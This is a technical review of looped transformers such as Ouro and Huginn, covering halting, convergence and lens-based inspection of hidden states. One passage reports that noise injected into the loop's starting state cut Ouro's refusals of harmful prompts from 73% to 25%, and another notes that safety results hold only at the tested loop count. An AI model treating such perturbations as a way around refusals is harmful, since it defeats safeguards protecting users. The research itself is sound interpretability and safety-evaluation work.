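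According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to choose which loop's state to turn into a prediction, so it saves no computation. An inspector can therefore record all four states even for a token whose gate selects loop 2. A version that stopped early would leave different numbers of states for different tokens. Zhu and colleagues also partly blame variable depth for the failure of reinforcement learning to improve Ouro, because fast text-generation software assumes that every token takes the same path.

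### Stopping when the prediction settles

Huginn has no gate, but it can stop early without further training. Geiping and colleagues compare the output probabilities after successive loops using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and stop when the divergence falls below 0.0005. This limit is strict enough that, with only two candidate tokens, the model would run another loop if the probability of the more likely token rose from 90% to 91%, a divergence of about 0.0006. On a conversation benchmark, the rule lowered Huginn's score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

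The stopping rule depends on stability, which need not match what a person would call difficulty. When Huginn answered MMLU questions in free-form chat, it stopped earliest on high school mathematics, even though its mathematical ability was modest. It needed an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios.

If one token stops after 10 loops and the next runs for 20, the second token has no matching cache entries from the first for its last 10 loops. Huginn then uses the first token's deepest available entry, the one from loop 10. Entries from different loops work together because the same weights produced them. An inspector tracing information between tokens needs to know how many loops each token ran, because a state from loop 20 may have drawn on one from loop 10.

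Geiping and colleagues also started each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which saved one or two loops on average. Unlike ordinary looping in depth, this passes a hidden state directly from one token to the next. It requires no retraining, so an inspector cannot tell from Huginn's weights alone whether the model is run this way.

### Difficulty and correctness

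In the objective that Zhu and colleagues used, the exit probabilities determine both where to stop and how much training each loop receives. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these roles. They trained small four-layer models, with up to six loops, on the kind of arithmetic expressions that Zhu and colleagues had used. Each expression had up to ten operations, and they measured difficulty by the number of operations.

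Some of the models learned a gate like Ouro's. Others had no gate, and each loop's error had a fixed weight in training that was the same for every input. In the most successful version, the weights for the six loops were 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17%. After training, Popescu and colleagues made these models stop looping when the leading answer's score exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin.

The learned gates did respond to difficulty, giving expressions with more operations a higher probability of a late exit. But models with these gates needed more loops and made more mistakes than the fixed-weight models, which reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops and 99% with about 1.6. With the same preference for early loops, models with a simple gate needed 2.8 loops for 95%, models with a more complex gate needed 3.6, and neither kind reached 98%. On a second task, deciding whether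 a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, almost all versions scored about 99%, and the models with gates again used more loops.

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to their hidden states. The new gates worked well on the fixed-weight models but did not improve the models trained with a gate. So the gates could choose good exits, but joint training had produced worse states to choose from.

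Exiting late does not guarantee a correct answer. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's stopping rules with an ideal rule that always stops at the first loop with the correct answer, and found room for improvement. The ideal rule's score is inflated, however, because each loop gets another chance to answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. They did not directly test whether a gate's output predicts if a particular answer is right.

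On the released Ouro models, the gate and simpler rules performed about equally well. Popescu and colleagues compared them on six benchmarks for each of the two model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the 12 comparisons and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three. Most differences in accuracy were under one point and came from single runs.

In the small fixed-weight models, output uncertainty tracked difficulty, measured by the number of operations, almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. The distance that the hidden state moved in each loop correlated much less with difficulty, averaging 0.35 and 0.69, and the correlations differed widely between runs. A long path through hidden-state space is thus weak evidence that a problem is hard.

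### More loops than in training

An operator can simply set a higher loop count than a model had in training. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Ouro-2.6B, both in its base form and in the version trained to reason in writing:

| Ouro-2.6B | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench, reasoning version | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
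| AIME 2025, reasoning version | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

The base model loses little at eight loops, but the reasoning version loses about half its score on both sets of competition problems. Long written solutions probably make the loss worse, because each token builds on the ones before it. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's layers with eight loops for the first 3 trillion tokens, then switched to four because training was unstable. They still describe everything above four loops as unfamiliar to Ouro, and the early training evidently did not preserve its ability to handle eight.

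They also report that Ouro's responses to harmful requests kept getting safer above four loops, even as its benchmark scores fell. A safety test result therefore applies to the loop count used in the test, which matters if a developer later raises the count.

Huginn tolerates extra loops better. Its predictions improved during training at every loop count Geiping and colleagues checked, up to 64. Its best GSM8K score under lenient marking was 47.2% with 64 loops, compared with 42.1% with 32. The higher score also used weights averaged from late in training, so the extra loops may explain only part of the gain.

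Training with more loops from the start is harder. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) compares plain looped models with six layers and 6, 9 or 12 loops. With more loops, the corrections to the weights swung back and forth early in training, and at high loop counts the hidden states grew out of control. Huginn's first abandoned run failed because each loop made the hidden states at different positions more alike, until they were nearly the same for every token.

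Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace the growth of the hidden state to the step that combines it with the prompt. They write one loop as

$$\mathbf{h}_{r+1}=\bar A\,\mathbf{h}_r+\bar B\,\mathbf{e}+\bar{\mathcal R}(\mathbf{h}_r,\mathbf{e})$$

where $\mathbf{h}_r$ is the state, $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedded prompt and $\bar{\mathcal R}$ stands for everything the layers add. Without that last term, the matrix $\bar A$ multiplies the old state again in every loop. A number that grows by 10% per loop is 21 times as large after 32 loops, while one that shrinks by 10% falls to about 3% of its size. In the runs that failed, $\bar A$ had learned to stretch the state in at least one direction or to leave its size unchanged, while in successful runs it shrank the state in every direction. Parcae's design forces each multiplier to lie between 0 and 1.

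The remedy worked in practice, even though leaving out the layers is a drastic simplification. Prairie and colleagues trained looped models at five learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the weights. A plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with extra rescaling of the states succeeded at the two lowest, and Parcae succeeded at all five. With an average of eight loops in training, Parcae also predicted text better than untied models of the same size at four sizes from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

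Prairie and colleagues trained models of 140 and 370 million parameters with averages of 2 to 12 loops and ran them with up to 24. Although the models were stable, the gains levelled off near the average loop count used in training. Running more loops than that did little harm, but it was no substitute for training with more loops.

*DeepLoop* (2026) gives the existing state more weight relative to what each layer adds, and this weight increases with depth. The reason is that adjusting one layer in a looped model affects every loop at once, so the effects can accumulate more than in an untied model of the same depth. The tests used models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, roughly 0.1 and 0.35 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the rule works in large models.

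The same looped design can extrapolate in one run and fail in another. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests models on adding binary numbers longer than those they trained on. Some models with 20 loops stayed accurate far beyond the trained lengths, while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after those lengths. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.087, compared with less than 0.01 for untied models, which failed consistently.

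### The loops that training scored

Ouro's training objective includes the prediction error after every loop, so each of its four states is trained to support a prediction. Huginn's training draws the number of loops at random and measures the error only after the last one. It almost never drew fewer than five loops, so the coda was hardly trained on the earliest states. If an inspector passes one of those states through the coda and gets nonsense, the state may still contain useful information in a form that the coda wasn't trained to decode.

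In an experiment with the 140-million-parameter Parcae, the sampling method greatly affected how well the model predicted with one loop. Prairie and colleagues first drew one loop count for each batch on a chip. The trained model predicted well with eight loops, but with one loop its average error was 8.99, about as uncertain as an even choice among 8,000 tokens. Drawing a separate count for every text in the batch cut that error to 3.38, equivalent to an even choice among about 30 tokens, and hardly changed the error at eight loops. These errors don't measure whether such training also makes a state's contents easier to interpret.

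*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) identifies two choices that shape a looped model's fixed point, a state that a further loop leaves unchanged. One is which loops are scored, and the other is how the prompt enters each loop.

Different models can also be at different stages of their computation after the same number of loops. Prairie and colleagues found that the number of loops Parcae models needed to approach their best performance grew roughly in proportion to the average number used in training. By their formula, a model trained with an average of 12 loops is about as far along after six loops as a model trained with an average of six is after three.

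## How the hidden state changes from one loop to the next

How much the hidden state changes between loops affects whether a finding about one loop holds in the others. If the state stops changing, further loops repeat the same calculation, so a finding about one of them applies to the rest.

### A two-layer block worked by hand

Suppose that the hidden state is a single number and the block has two layers. The first layer turns $x$ into $0.5x+1$, and the second subtracts 1. Starting from 4, the state runs as follows:

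| Loop | After layer one | After layer two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

The two layers together halve the number, so the state at the end of each loop tends to 0, the block's fixed point. The state between the layers tends to 1. In the limit, the state still cycles from 0 to 1 and back within each loop, and each layer has its own fixed point.

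*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) proves that this holds for looped blocks in general. Once the state at the end of the loop stops changing, the first layer receives the same input on every loop and gives the same output, and so does each layer after it.

The toy block settles because every loop halves the distance to the fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives the general rule. If each loop multiplies the distance by at most some number $L$ below 1, then after $T$ loops

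$$\|h^{(T)}-h^{*}\|\le L^{T}\,\|h^{(0)}-h^{*}\|$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting state and $h^{*}$ the fixed point. It applies this rule to models like Ouro, but acknowledges that a trained block may not meet the condition. A block that turned $x$ into $-x$ would send 4 to −4 and back forever, and one that added 1 would drift without end.

### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues tested Huginn, Ouro-1.4B, a 770-million-parameter Parcae and a retrofitted Llama, a looped model that other researchers made from the untied Llama 3.2 1B. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K. They treated the last loop's state as an approximate fixed point and measured, layer by layer, how far the earlier states were from it.

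In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, the state after each layer quickly approached a fixed point specific to that layer. Ouro's state kept drifting, even though its steps from one loop to the next became small. Small steps can still add up to a large change, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while its terms shrink to zero. But Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so its behavior over 128 loops is weak evidence of how it works in normal use.

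When the state settles, so does the attention. For a given layer, let $X_t$ be the input in loop $t$ and $S_t$ the resulting attention weights. Blayney and colleagues show that

$$\|S_t-S_{t-1}\|\le\frac{B\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\|X_t-X_{t-1}\|$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the inputs, $\kappa$ measures the size of the layer's query and key matrices multiplied together, and $d$ is the length of a key. The matrices are the same in every loop, so attention can change only as much as the state allows. The measurements agree. Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern resembled its own pattern in other loops more than it resembled the patterns of other layers. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns drifted at higher loop counts.

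The tokens of a text settle after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop and stays below that threshold. In Huginn, some tokens converged before others that came earlier in the text, and a token's position was only weakly related to when it converged (a rank correlation of 0.14). An inspector therefore can't assume that the whole text has settled by a given early loop.

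*Towards Looped Models Done Right* also tests for fixed points indirectly. If the hidden state reaches a fixed point, extra loops should not change the predictions, and later tokens should need only the last loop's cache entries. A model trained with five loops failed both tests when training sent corrections back through all five. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose by more than 25% with 64 loops and by 21% with the reduced cache. When training sent corrections back through only the last two loops, perplexity rose by at most 2% with 64 loops and at most 3% with the reduced cache. Developers adopted this shortcut to save memory, but it also seems to be enough to produce fixed points.

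Tests of sharing the last loop's cache entries have given conflicting results for Ouro. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, an earlier study found that sharing them ruined Ouro's GSM8K score, while Zhu and colleagues saw almost no loss. The difference may be because Zhu and colleagues shared entries only while the model wrote its answer.

### What makes a block settle

The three models that settled have re-read loops, while Ouro has a carry loop. To test whether input injection makes the difference, Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer models, varying input injection and the placement of the steps that rescale the state. No version settled without input injection. Most versions with it settled, but one with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps remained unstable.

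One of the unstable versions appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity, a common measure that compares only the directions of states. Its state grew longer in every loop, so each layer's contribution became relatively small and the state's direction hardly changed. The distance between successive states showed no convergence.

Prairie and colleagues' simplified equation explains part of this effect. In the equation, a matrix multiplies the old state in every loop. Without input injection, the old state passes on at full strength, whereas an injection matrix with the usual small random starting weights shrinks it. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) similarly says that the state can drift away from the prompt unless the prompt is supplied repeatedly.

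To test this in trained models, Blayney and colleagues replaced that matrix in a 140-million-parameter Parcae with one fixed multiplier. They trained versions with multipliers from 0.25 to 1 on up to 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. With a multiplier of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. With 0.25, the state and the predictions both stayed steady. Because the versions differed only in the multiplier, these results are good evidence that the multiplier caused the instability, at least in a small model. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps a model reason or restricts it.

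### Processing stages that repeat in every loop

Earlier studies of untied models divide the layers into rough stages. Early layers tend to gather information from other tokens, middle layers hold a general representation of the text, and late layers turn it into a prediction. Blayney and colleagues call these "stages of inference" and ask whether a looped model spreads them over all its loops or repeats them in each one.

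They tracked the first stage with a mixing score, which measures how widely a token's attention is spread:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{-\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}}{\log i}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that the token at position $i$ gives to the token at position $j$. At position 4, the score is 1 if attention is spread evenly over all four tokens, 0.5 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it all goes to one. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and the layer's score is the average over all its heads and positions.

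In each of the four models, the scores rose and fell in a pattern that repeated every loop. Blayney and colleagues compared each loop's pattern, together with any prelude and coda, with that of an untied model. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Their general claim that loops mirror untied models therefore fits Llama and Parcae well, fits Ouro moderately and does not fit Huginn. The match is least surprising for the retrofitted Llama, whose layers came from the untied model used for comparison.

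They attribute Huginn's result to its frequent rescaling, which prevents the few very large values that earlier work links to these stages. To test this, they disabled the part of the retrofitted Llama that produces such values, and the model's loops stopped resembling those of the untied model.

Training a model from scratch can also produce repeating stages. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with four loops and measured the error only after the last one, so training did not directly reward the earlier loops for resembling a complete model. Stages still appeared in every loop. Ouro-2.6B, which has duplicated layers, goes through the stages twice per loop, once in each half of its stack.

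This means that some of what inspectors know about the layers of untied models should carry over to looped ones. It carries over least to Huginn, one of the two most studied looped models. Because Ouro has no coda, the late layers of each loop bring the state close to a next-token prediction, and the early layers of the next loop have to undo this.

### Huginn's circling and drifting states

Geiping and colleagues had already plotted the path of Huginn's state for a few prompts, including a mathematics problem, a question about Goethe's *Faust* and a request for help making a bomb. Their plots show the six directions, out of 5,280, in which the states varied most.

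At many tokens, including those in the name "Goethe", the hidden state settled at a fixed point. In a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelet", the state at "3" went round in circles. In the bomb request, whose writer had been "wronged" at school, the state at the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call the circular paths orbits and the steady drifts sliders. Both differ from the cycle inside a loop, because the state changes even when it is measured at the same layer in every loop.

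Geiping and colleagues restarted some of these tokens from up to five random states, and each token ended at the same fixed point or in the same orbit, so the patterns are not accidents of the random start. Their purpose is much less certain. The researchers suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some small untied models, and that the model might use sliders to count loops. They did not move a state to another point on its orbit to see whether the answer changed. They also describe slow convergence on key words as deliberation, but slow convergence does not show what the model is computing.

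Blayney and colleagues later checked every token in the GSM8K test problems. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point when the model had no system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots, 0.14% failed, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. When padding of the same length replaced the prompt, 0.05% failed, so the prompt's wording mattered as well as its length. Almost none of the retrofitted Llama's tokens failed to reach a fixed point.

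These shares depend on a generous definition. The method labels a token as having reached a fixed point if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90% of the loops. The two states can therefore be up to 18 degrees apart, which is a distance of about 32% of their length if they are equally long. A state could keep moving in a small orbit and still count as having reached a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact shares vary with them, though orbits and sliders remained rare under every setting they tried.

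### Eight models measured loop by loop

Olszowiec and colleagues applied the same five measurements, which they call lenses, to eight models from four families. The models were Ouro in two sizes, each in a base and a reasoning ("Thinking") version, plus LoopUS, Parcae-1.3B, Huginn and Rec-OLMo. The lenses measure whether the hidden state settles, when the model's leading token stops changing, which loop gives the best predictions, whether attention heads change roles, and how noise affects the output.

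A state counts as settled if its steps in the last third of the loops are less than a quarter as long as those in the first third. A token counts as decided at the first loop after which the leading candidate never changes. The model predicted each next token of the prompt, where the correct answer is known, so that the loops' predictions could be compared.

| Model (loops run) | Tokens that settle | Answer tokens decided in loop 1, MATH problems | Prompt prediction accuracy: first / best / last loop |
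|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (6) | 10–19% | 82% | 53.4 / 60.5 / 58.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (6) | 40–62% | 83% | 48.4 / 50.5 / 46.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B (6) | 93–96% | 89% | 56.1 / 60.4 / 60.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (6) | 86–92% | 90% | 47.6 / 48.6 / 45.2% |
| LoopUS (20) | 100% | 34% | 24.0 / 42.1 / 42.0% |
| Parcae-1.3B (8) | 100% | 90% | 36.8 / 40.4 / 40.2% |
| Huginn (16) | 98–99% | 42% | 45.4 / 62.2 / 62.0% |
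| Rec-OLMo (16) | 100% | 88% | 43.7 / 45.5 / 45.3% |

Ouro-2.6B settles by this measure, which requires only that its steps shrink, so it may not reach a fixed point. In six of the eight models, the first loop decided most answer tokens, and later loops mainly made the model more confident in them. LoopUS needed two loops to decide most of them. Huginn changed its leading candidate about one and a half times per token on average, and it took 8 to 11 loops to decide 90% of tokens.

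The prediction results show diminishing returns from additional loops. Huginn made 95% of its gain by loop 8 to 10 and then stayed level, while LoopUS made almost all of its gain in its second loop. The base versions of Ouro were best at loop 3 or 4 and slightly worse by loop 6, which is two loops more than they were trained with. The Thinking versions were usually best at loop 1 or 2. These results measure how well the models predict the text of a prompt, which is a different skill from solving the problem in it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the larger Thinking version solved far more competition problems with four loops than with one.

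Harder problems did not produce visibly different dynamics. The share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. Only Huginn on simple arithmetic showed a clear trend, where the leading token changed 1.3 times for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers. These models write out their solutions, so a harder problem may take more tokens without any single token being harder.

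Attention heads mostly kept their roles from loop to loop. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that studying the heads in one loop is enough to know their roles in all loops. This is somewhat too strong, because they examined only the last layer of each block and measured where the heads attended, not what information they moved. In Ouro, the heads' attention to the first token also jumped from loop 1 to loop 2, so loop 1 would be a poor choice as the one loop to study.

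They present the noise test partly as a test of stability under disturbed prompts, but they added noise only to the loop's starting state and never changed the wording of a prompt. Noise twice as large as that state cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of safety test prompts from 73% to 25%, mostly because the model lost track of the request. Of 73 answers that replaced a refusal, only 12 complied with the harmful prompt, while 24 answered a harmless request that the model had misread or invented.

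In the re-read models, noise barely changed the rates of refusal and broken text, but it did change the wording. Huginn's answers had a similarity of only 0.62 to 0.66 to the originals, where 1 means identical text, even though the software always picked the most probable token. Random starts may lead to nearly the same state, as Geiping and colleagues' plots suggest, but a small difference in the state can change one word and therefore the text that follows.

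### Whether small late changes matter

These results could mean that late loops do nothing of interest, since the state has almost stopped moving, most tokens are decided, and the leading token usually stops changing before the state settles. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* provides some support for this. It describes a small network that is trained to predict the final state directly and replaces the loops while the model reads a prompt. Models using this network scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower on average than models that ran all their loops, so it can reproduce much, but not all, of what the loops do.

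Yet the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that the toy model answers "yes" when its state is above 0.3 and "no" otherwise. It would say "yes" after the first three loops, with states of 2, 1 and 0.5, and switch to "no" at 0.25, after the smallest step so far. In a model that scores tokens directly from the state $h$, the lead of token $A$ over token $B$ is

$$m=(w_A-w_B)\cdot h$$

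where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. A change $\delta$ reverses the order if $(w_A-w_B)\cdot\delta<-m$. When the lead is small, a tiny change in the right direction is enough, while a large change in an irrelevant direction has no effect. Huginn's coda makes the relation more complicated, but the same reasoning applies.

Huginn's arithmetic results suggest that some late changes matter. Geiping and colleagues found that it could add several two- or three-digit numbers with any consistency only when it ran more than 16 loops, though each result rests on only 50 trials. Olszowiec and colleagues classed at least 98% of Huginn's tokens as settled by loop 16, but they stopped the model there and treated the leading token as final, so their method could not detect later changes.

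Averages over tokens can hide changes in the few tokens that matter. On MATH, 90% of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's answer tokens are settled in the first loop, but in a solution of 1,000 tokens that leaves about 100 unsettled, and a wrong digit in one of them can make the answer wrong. A loop can also matter without changing the current prediction, because later tokens read its cache entries. Ouro did badly on GSM8K when it kept only the first loop's entries. However, the fourth loop hardly changed the Thinking version's scores on competition problems, which supports the view that later loops do little.

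Telling the two readings apart would require changing what the late loops do. A researcher could run a model normally, undo the last few loops' changes to one token's state, and check both that token's prediction and the final answer. As a control, the researcher would make equally large changes in random directions. If the late loops do nothing of interest, undoing their changes should rarely alter an answer, even at a token that carries the result of a sum. It should alter far more answers than the random changes do if small changes decide answers. The cache entries from those loops would need the same test, since a loop may pass on information that only a later token uses.

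The test problems also need to make a single token hard to predict, for example by asking for the result of a long sum without written steps. If late loops contribute to the calculation, the correct answer should become stable at a later loop as the number of operations increases.

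## Reading the hidden state as words or with probes

Researchers cannot learn what a hidden state contains from how far it moves in a loop. They can instead convert the state into token probabilities, much as the model does at its output, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one chosen fact in the state.

### The logit lens and the coda lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to show how an untied transformer arrives at a prediction. The method takes a hidden state $h$ from partway up the stack and treats it as if it were the last one:

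$$p_{\text{logit}}=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and $W$ is the output matrix. If the state after layer 20 of a 32-layer model gives "Paris" the highest probability, the model already seems to favor "Paris" by that layer.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the logit lens in effect sets to zero what each of the last 12 layers would have added to the state. A later variant, the tuned lens, uses a trained linear map at each layer to estimate what the remaining layers would do.

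In Huginn, two coda layers stand between the loops and the output matrix. The coda lens includes them, with $C$ for the coda:

$$p_{\text{coda}}=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(C(\text{norm}(h)))\big)$$

At the end of a loop, the coda lens gives the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains that the logit lens gives the equivalent prediction for Ouro, because Ouro has no coda. The coda's attention can bring in information from earlier positions, so a word in the coda lens's readout may not come from the state being inspected.

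### Why a looped model seems easier to read

If a looped model may stop after any loop, its output layers must be able to turn the state after each loop into a usable token. Training an untied model does not require the same of the state after an intermediate layer, such as layer 20.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared two looped models with Qwen3.6-27B, an untied model with 64 layers. They applied the logit lens at many depths and counted how often its leading token was the one the model went on to write:

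| Model | State | Leading token matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | inside a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn | throughout the loops | 15–25% |
| Huginn | after the coda | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

Ouro's hidden states are readable at the points where training measured the prediction error, and hardly anywhere else. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, the prediction read from the state at the end of the third loop matched the final prediction for 92% of tokens. The prediction read 47 layers later, one layer before the end of the fourth loop, matched for only 71%. Huginn's hidden states are weakly readable at every depth. Wang and Reid attribute this to training with random loop counts, which exposed the output layers to states from many depths.

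A model that always runs the same number of loops and is scored only on the last one during training offers no such assurance. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested small models that had memorized facts about 20,000 to 100,000 individuals. After the first loop, the models' own output layers scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits on the facts, where higher is better. A lens fitted separately to the same states scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits, so some of the poor scores were due to the readout rather than missing information. When training scored every loop and gave each its own readout, models trained on 100,000 individuals lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy if stopped after the first loop. That experiment changed the scoring and the readouts together, so it can't separate their effects.

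Even an accurate readout only ranks possible next tokens at one position. It does not show the steps behind the leading token, and it misses any idea that no single token expresses. A loop can also do work that leaves the readout unchanged. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tested small models on following a path around a ring of ten nodes. In one model, the most common decoded position stayed the same for two loops, advanced one place, stayed the same again and then jumped seven places.

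A token decoded from the hidden state may play no part in the later computation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore combines the logit lens with experiments that alter the hidden state.

### Intermediate results in Huginn's arithmetic

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, by Wenquan Lu and colleagues, used both lenses to look for unwritten reasoning in Huginn. The test questions had the form "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", and the prompt instructed Huginn to give just the answer. With 16 loops, Huginn answered only 19% of 2,000 such questions correctly.

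The researchers read the state at the last position of the prompt after each of Huginn's 68 layer applications. On the first 100 questions, the two lenses gave nearly opposite results. These are the five leading tokens for one question in the sixteenth loop:

| State read | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
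| After the block's fourth layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

With the logit lens, the first three layers of the block produced many number tokens and the fourth produced almost none. With the coda lens, nearly all the leading tokens after the fourth layer were numbers or minus signs, while the first two layers produced almost none. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes to both the next loop and the coda.

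Of these readings, Huginn itself performs only one, passing the fourth layer's output through the coda. The coda never received the first layer's output in training, so its failure there is unsurprising. The logit lens results are harder to explain. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens worked best after the fourth layer, where it failed for Lu and colleagues. Wang and Reid averaged over all positions in eight chat conversations, while Lu and colleagues read the last position of arithmetic prompts, which may account for the difference. A lens that works on one layer or one kind of text may not work on another.

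For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, where the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. They ranked the tokens for both results after every loop, using the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should rise towards the top of the ranking before 7 does.

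This did not happen. Both tokens rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result ranked higher than the intermediate one. The paper calls this ordering consistent, but it also reports, without explaining why, that the two tokens swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples. It concludes that evidence for a readable latent chain of thought is limited.

Huginn's scores on GSM8K also showed no sign of hidden reasoning. Without written steps, its accuracy was 3.11% with four loops, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256.

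The negative result has several possible explanations. Huginn may compute such small sums directly, without an intermediate result. Or it may compute the intermediate result at an earlier position that Lu and colleagues did not examine, such as the closing parenthesis. Their comparison token was "the", so the early rise of both results may show only that Huginn was predicting a digit. An unrelated digit would have been a better control. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that latent reasoning could be too subtle or spread out for these tools to detect, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

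### Changing answers to multiple-choice questions

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about the same model. Cui and Ye wrote 260 four-choice questions on facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, and ran Huginn for 30 loops on each question, with the options in 25 orders. After every loop, they used the coda lens to find the probability of each option.

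At first the options had similar probabilities, and then one became more likely than the others. Asked what starfish are, for example, Huginn first favored "fish" and later switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, one option led for at least three loops in a row before another overtook it. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest, though Cui and Ye do not say whether they mean percentage points. They describe the pattern as search and backtracking, and call Huginn's states "decoder-ready". They say that the trajectory of these states is the model's reasoning and that it can be read.

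Some of the paper's figures are weaker than they appear. The abstract says that implausible wrong options shortened the first phase by 54%, but according to the main text the phase was 54% longer with plausible options, which makes it about 35% shorter with implausible ones. The option that Huginn abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but the rate should be about 33%, because its table divides all the abandoned options among the three wrong answers.

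The claim that every state is ready to be decoded is also too strong for the earliest loops, because the coda received little training on their states. An apparent early preference for one option may partly reflect this lack of training.

Cui and Ye's findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. Both studies applied the coda lens to the state at the end of each loop, so the choice of lens doesn't explain their different conclusions. Cui and Ye used multiple-choice prompts, which already contain the answers, while Lu and colleagues used arithmetic prompts, which don't contain the intermediate sums. More importantly, Cui and Ye treat a changing preference among answers as reasoning, whereas Lu and colleagues looked for an intermediate result that appears before the final one. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. Cui and Ye show that an inspector can follow Huginn's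 provisional answer from loop to loop, but they don't show how Huginn arrives at it. Neither study altered the hidden states to see whether the answer would change.

Another lens, the Jacobian lens, did find an intermediate idea in Ouro. It measures how small changes in a state affect a later state, averaged over many texts, and uses this to map the state to the later one before converting it into tokens. Wang and Reid applied it to a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The middle layers of Ouro's first loop gave words for footwear, and those of its second loop gave "Italy", which is neither in the prompt nor the answer. When asked a similar question about the currency before 2002, Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and words related to Italy hardly appeared in its states.

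The Jacobian lens misses information that is not affecting the next token. Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 20 words to remember, and the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. A different way of reading the same lens roughly doubled both averages, so the low figures reflect the limits of the lens more than how much the models remembered.

### What the output layers do not register

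Scoring every loop, as Ouro's training does, seems to guarantee a faithful readout, but it covers only those properties of the state that affect the prediction. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, demonstrate the gap with the length of the hidden state. Many models rescale the state to a standard size before the output matrix, so a state and one ten times as long give the same prediction. For a prediction error $\mathcal L$ and a state $h$, it follows that

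$$\nabla_h\mathcal L\cdot h=0$$

Lengthening a loop's state does not change that loop's error, so training on that error does not directly affect the state's length. But the next loop receives the state at its full length, so training on later loops' errors can still affect it indirectly. This effect weakens as the state grows.

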